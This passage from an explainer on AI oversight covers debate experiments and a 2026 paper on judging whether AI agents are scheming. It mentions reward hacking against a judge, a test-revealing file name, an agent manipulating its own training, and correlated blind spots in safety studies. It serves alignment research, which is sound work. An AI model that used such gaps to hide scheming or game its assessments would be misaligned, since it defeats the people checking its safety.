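In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou were the first to train language models with the complete prover-estimator method. They used questions about long texts and could check the answers. Although they carefully matched the rewards to the theory, they present the results as a case of misaligned incentives. The proof evidently doesn't make the method easy to put into practice.

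Simpler debates have had some success. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model solve programming and logic problems while a weaker model judged its answers. The judge's score gave equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. In three of five pairings of models, adding a critic raised that score by 7 to 16 points compared with showing the judge only the answering model's side. In the other two, the critic was hardly better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without checking them. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

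*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes a Google DeepMind trial of debate as a training method. When one model trained on a judge's scores for its mathematics, the scores kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. Training with debate reduced this problem.

Both results support using a critic, but neither shows what happens when the critic can't locate the mistake. A critic can prove that a program is wrong by naming one input on which it fails, but an obfuscated argument has no equivalent counterexample. Irving said in 2025 that most experiments since the original debate paper had been too weak to detect the problem.

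### Questions on which experts disagree

Even if an opponent always found the crucial step, someone would still have to judge it correctly. Irving acknowledged that if people share a systematic bias, the answer could be wrong even after they check every branch of the tree.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, 2026) explores this problem without assuming dishonesty. In its hypothetical example, AI agents study whether the next generation of agents is safe to release. The findings go into an overall estimate of the probability that the new agent is scheming, meaning it is secretly pursuing an aim of its own.

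Nobody can test this by giving the new agent a chance to cause a disaster, so researchers rely on indirect evidence. They might train a small model to deceive people and see whether a test detects the deception. One subtask is to decide how much this experiment reveals about the much larger agent. Someone could split that into questions about how the two models were built and how they behave, but would still have to decide how much each similarity matters. Experts may disagree about this, but current methods assume that a single person can answer each subtask correctly.

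Agreement between experts isn't proof either. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, and gave up the idea only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. Physicists had time to correct the mistake, but an optimistic safety assessment might lead a company to release a dangerous agent before anyone discovers the error.

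AI agents may also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to a model that it is being tested. One worker could correctly approve the program, and another the calculations, without either noticing the file name.

Bowkis and colleagues still consider splitting useful, as long as people can judge each subtask more reliably than the whole question. They leave open how often this is true in alignment research.

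### Ten studies that share an assumption

A safety assessment can be badly wrong even if every study in it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a new agent isn't scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how agents behave. If that theory is wrong, all ten may be misleading.

For example, suppose a safe agent passes every study, while a scheming agent has a 10% chance of passing any given one. Before the studies, the researchers think the new agent is as likely to be scheming as safe. It then passes all ten studies.

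| How the studies can miss scheming | Chance that a scheming agent passes all ten | Chance that this agent is scheming |
|---|---|---|
| Each for its own separate reason | 1 in 10 billion | About 1 in 10 billion |
| All together, if the shared theory is wrong | 1 in 10 | About 1 in 11 |

The error rate for each study is 10% in both rows, so a worker who checks one paper would correctly report the same number for either. The mistake is multiplying the ten numbers together. A hundred more studies based on the same theory would not reduce the 1 in 11 risk, but one equally reliable study that didn't depend on the theory would reduce it to about 1%.

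Self-contained subtasks make connections between papers hard to see, because each worker receives only one paper. Asking every worker to list their paper's assumptions would help with the obvious ones, but researchers may not realise they are making an assumption. AI agents with the same training may also share blind spots, as may the people who review their work.

Comparing the papers two at a time wouldn't reveal every connection. Suppose two people each toss a coin, and a third reports whether the results match. Any two of these three facts are independent of each other, but knowing two tells you the third. Ten papers form 45 pairs but 1,013 groups of two or more. The connections can also change. If a new agent learns to manipulate its own training, every study that assumed it couldn't becomes unreliable at the same time.

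The revised prover-estimator debate deals with part of this. Bob can give a probability to each combination of answers, including the case where all the subclaims in a round are false together. But ten subclaims have 1,024 combinations, and Bob still has to know which subclaims are likely to fail together. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that existing methods don't combine connected probabilities satisfactorily. They suggest borrowing Bayesian belief networks, which are diagrams that engineers use to map how pieces of evidence depend on each other when assessing the safety of complex systems.

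An agent could instead choose a few important papers for people to read. That leaves fewer connections to consider, but people then have to trust the agent's choice.

### How researchers could test this

Bowkis and colleagues propose testing whether models can predict connected events. Delays to several flights from the same airport are a simple example. A model that treats the delays as independent would badly underestimate the chance that a storm holds up every flight. Researchers could score its predictions against what happened, without having to judge its reasoning.

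One proposed test of oversight methods is a form of sandwiching in which the tasks involve pieces of evidence connected in complicated ways, so that it covers combining answers as well as checking them. Researchers could also give the model completed research projects that are too recent to have been in its training data, and compare its conclusions with the known results.

Another proposal is to have an agent replace a large collection of papers with a few new studies that capture what the collection found. A second agent would read only the new studies and try to predict the original conclusions. People would have less to check and fewer connections to consider. But if the original papers share a mistaken assumption, the new studies could reproduce their conclusions perfectly and still be wrong.

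Bowkis and colleagues also want one team to have an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team, with help from AI, tries to find them. Since the first team would know where the errors were, researchers could see which kinds of error each review method misses.
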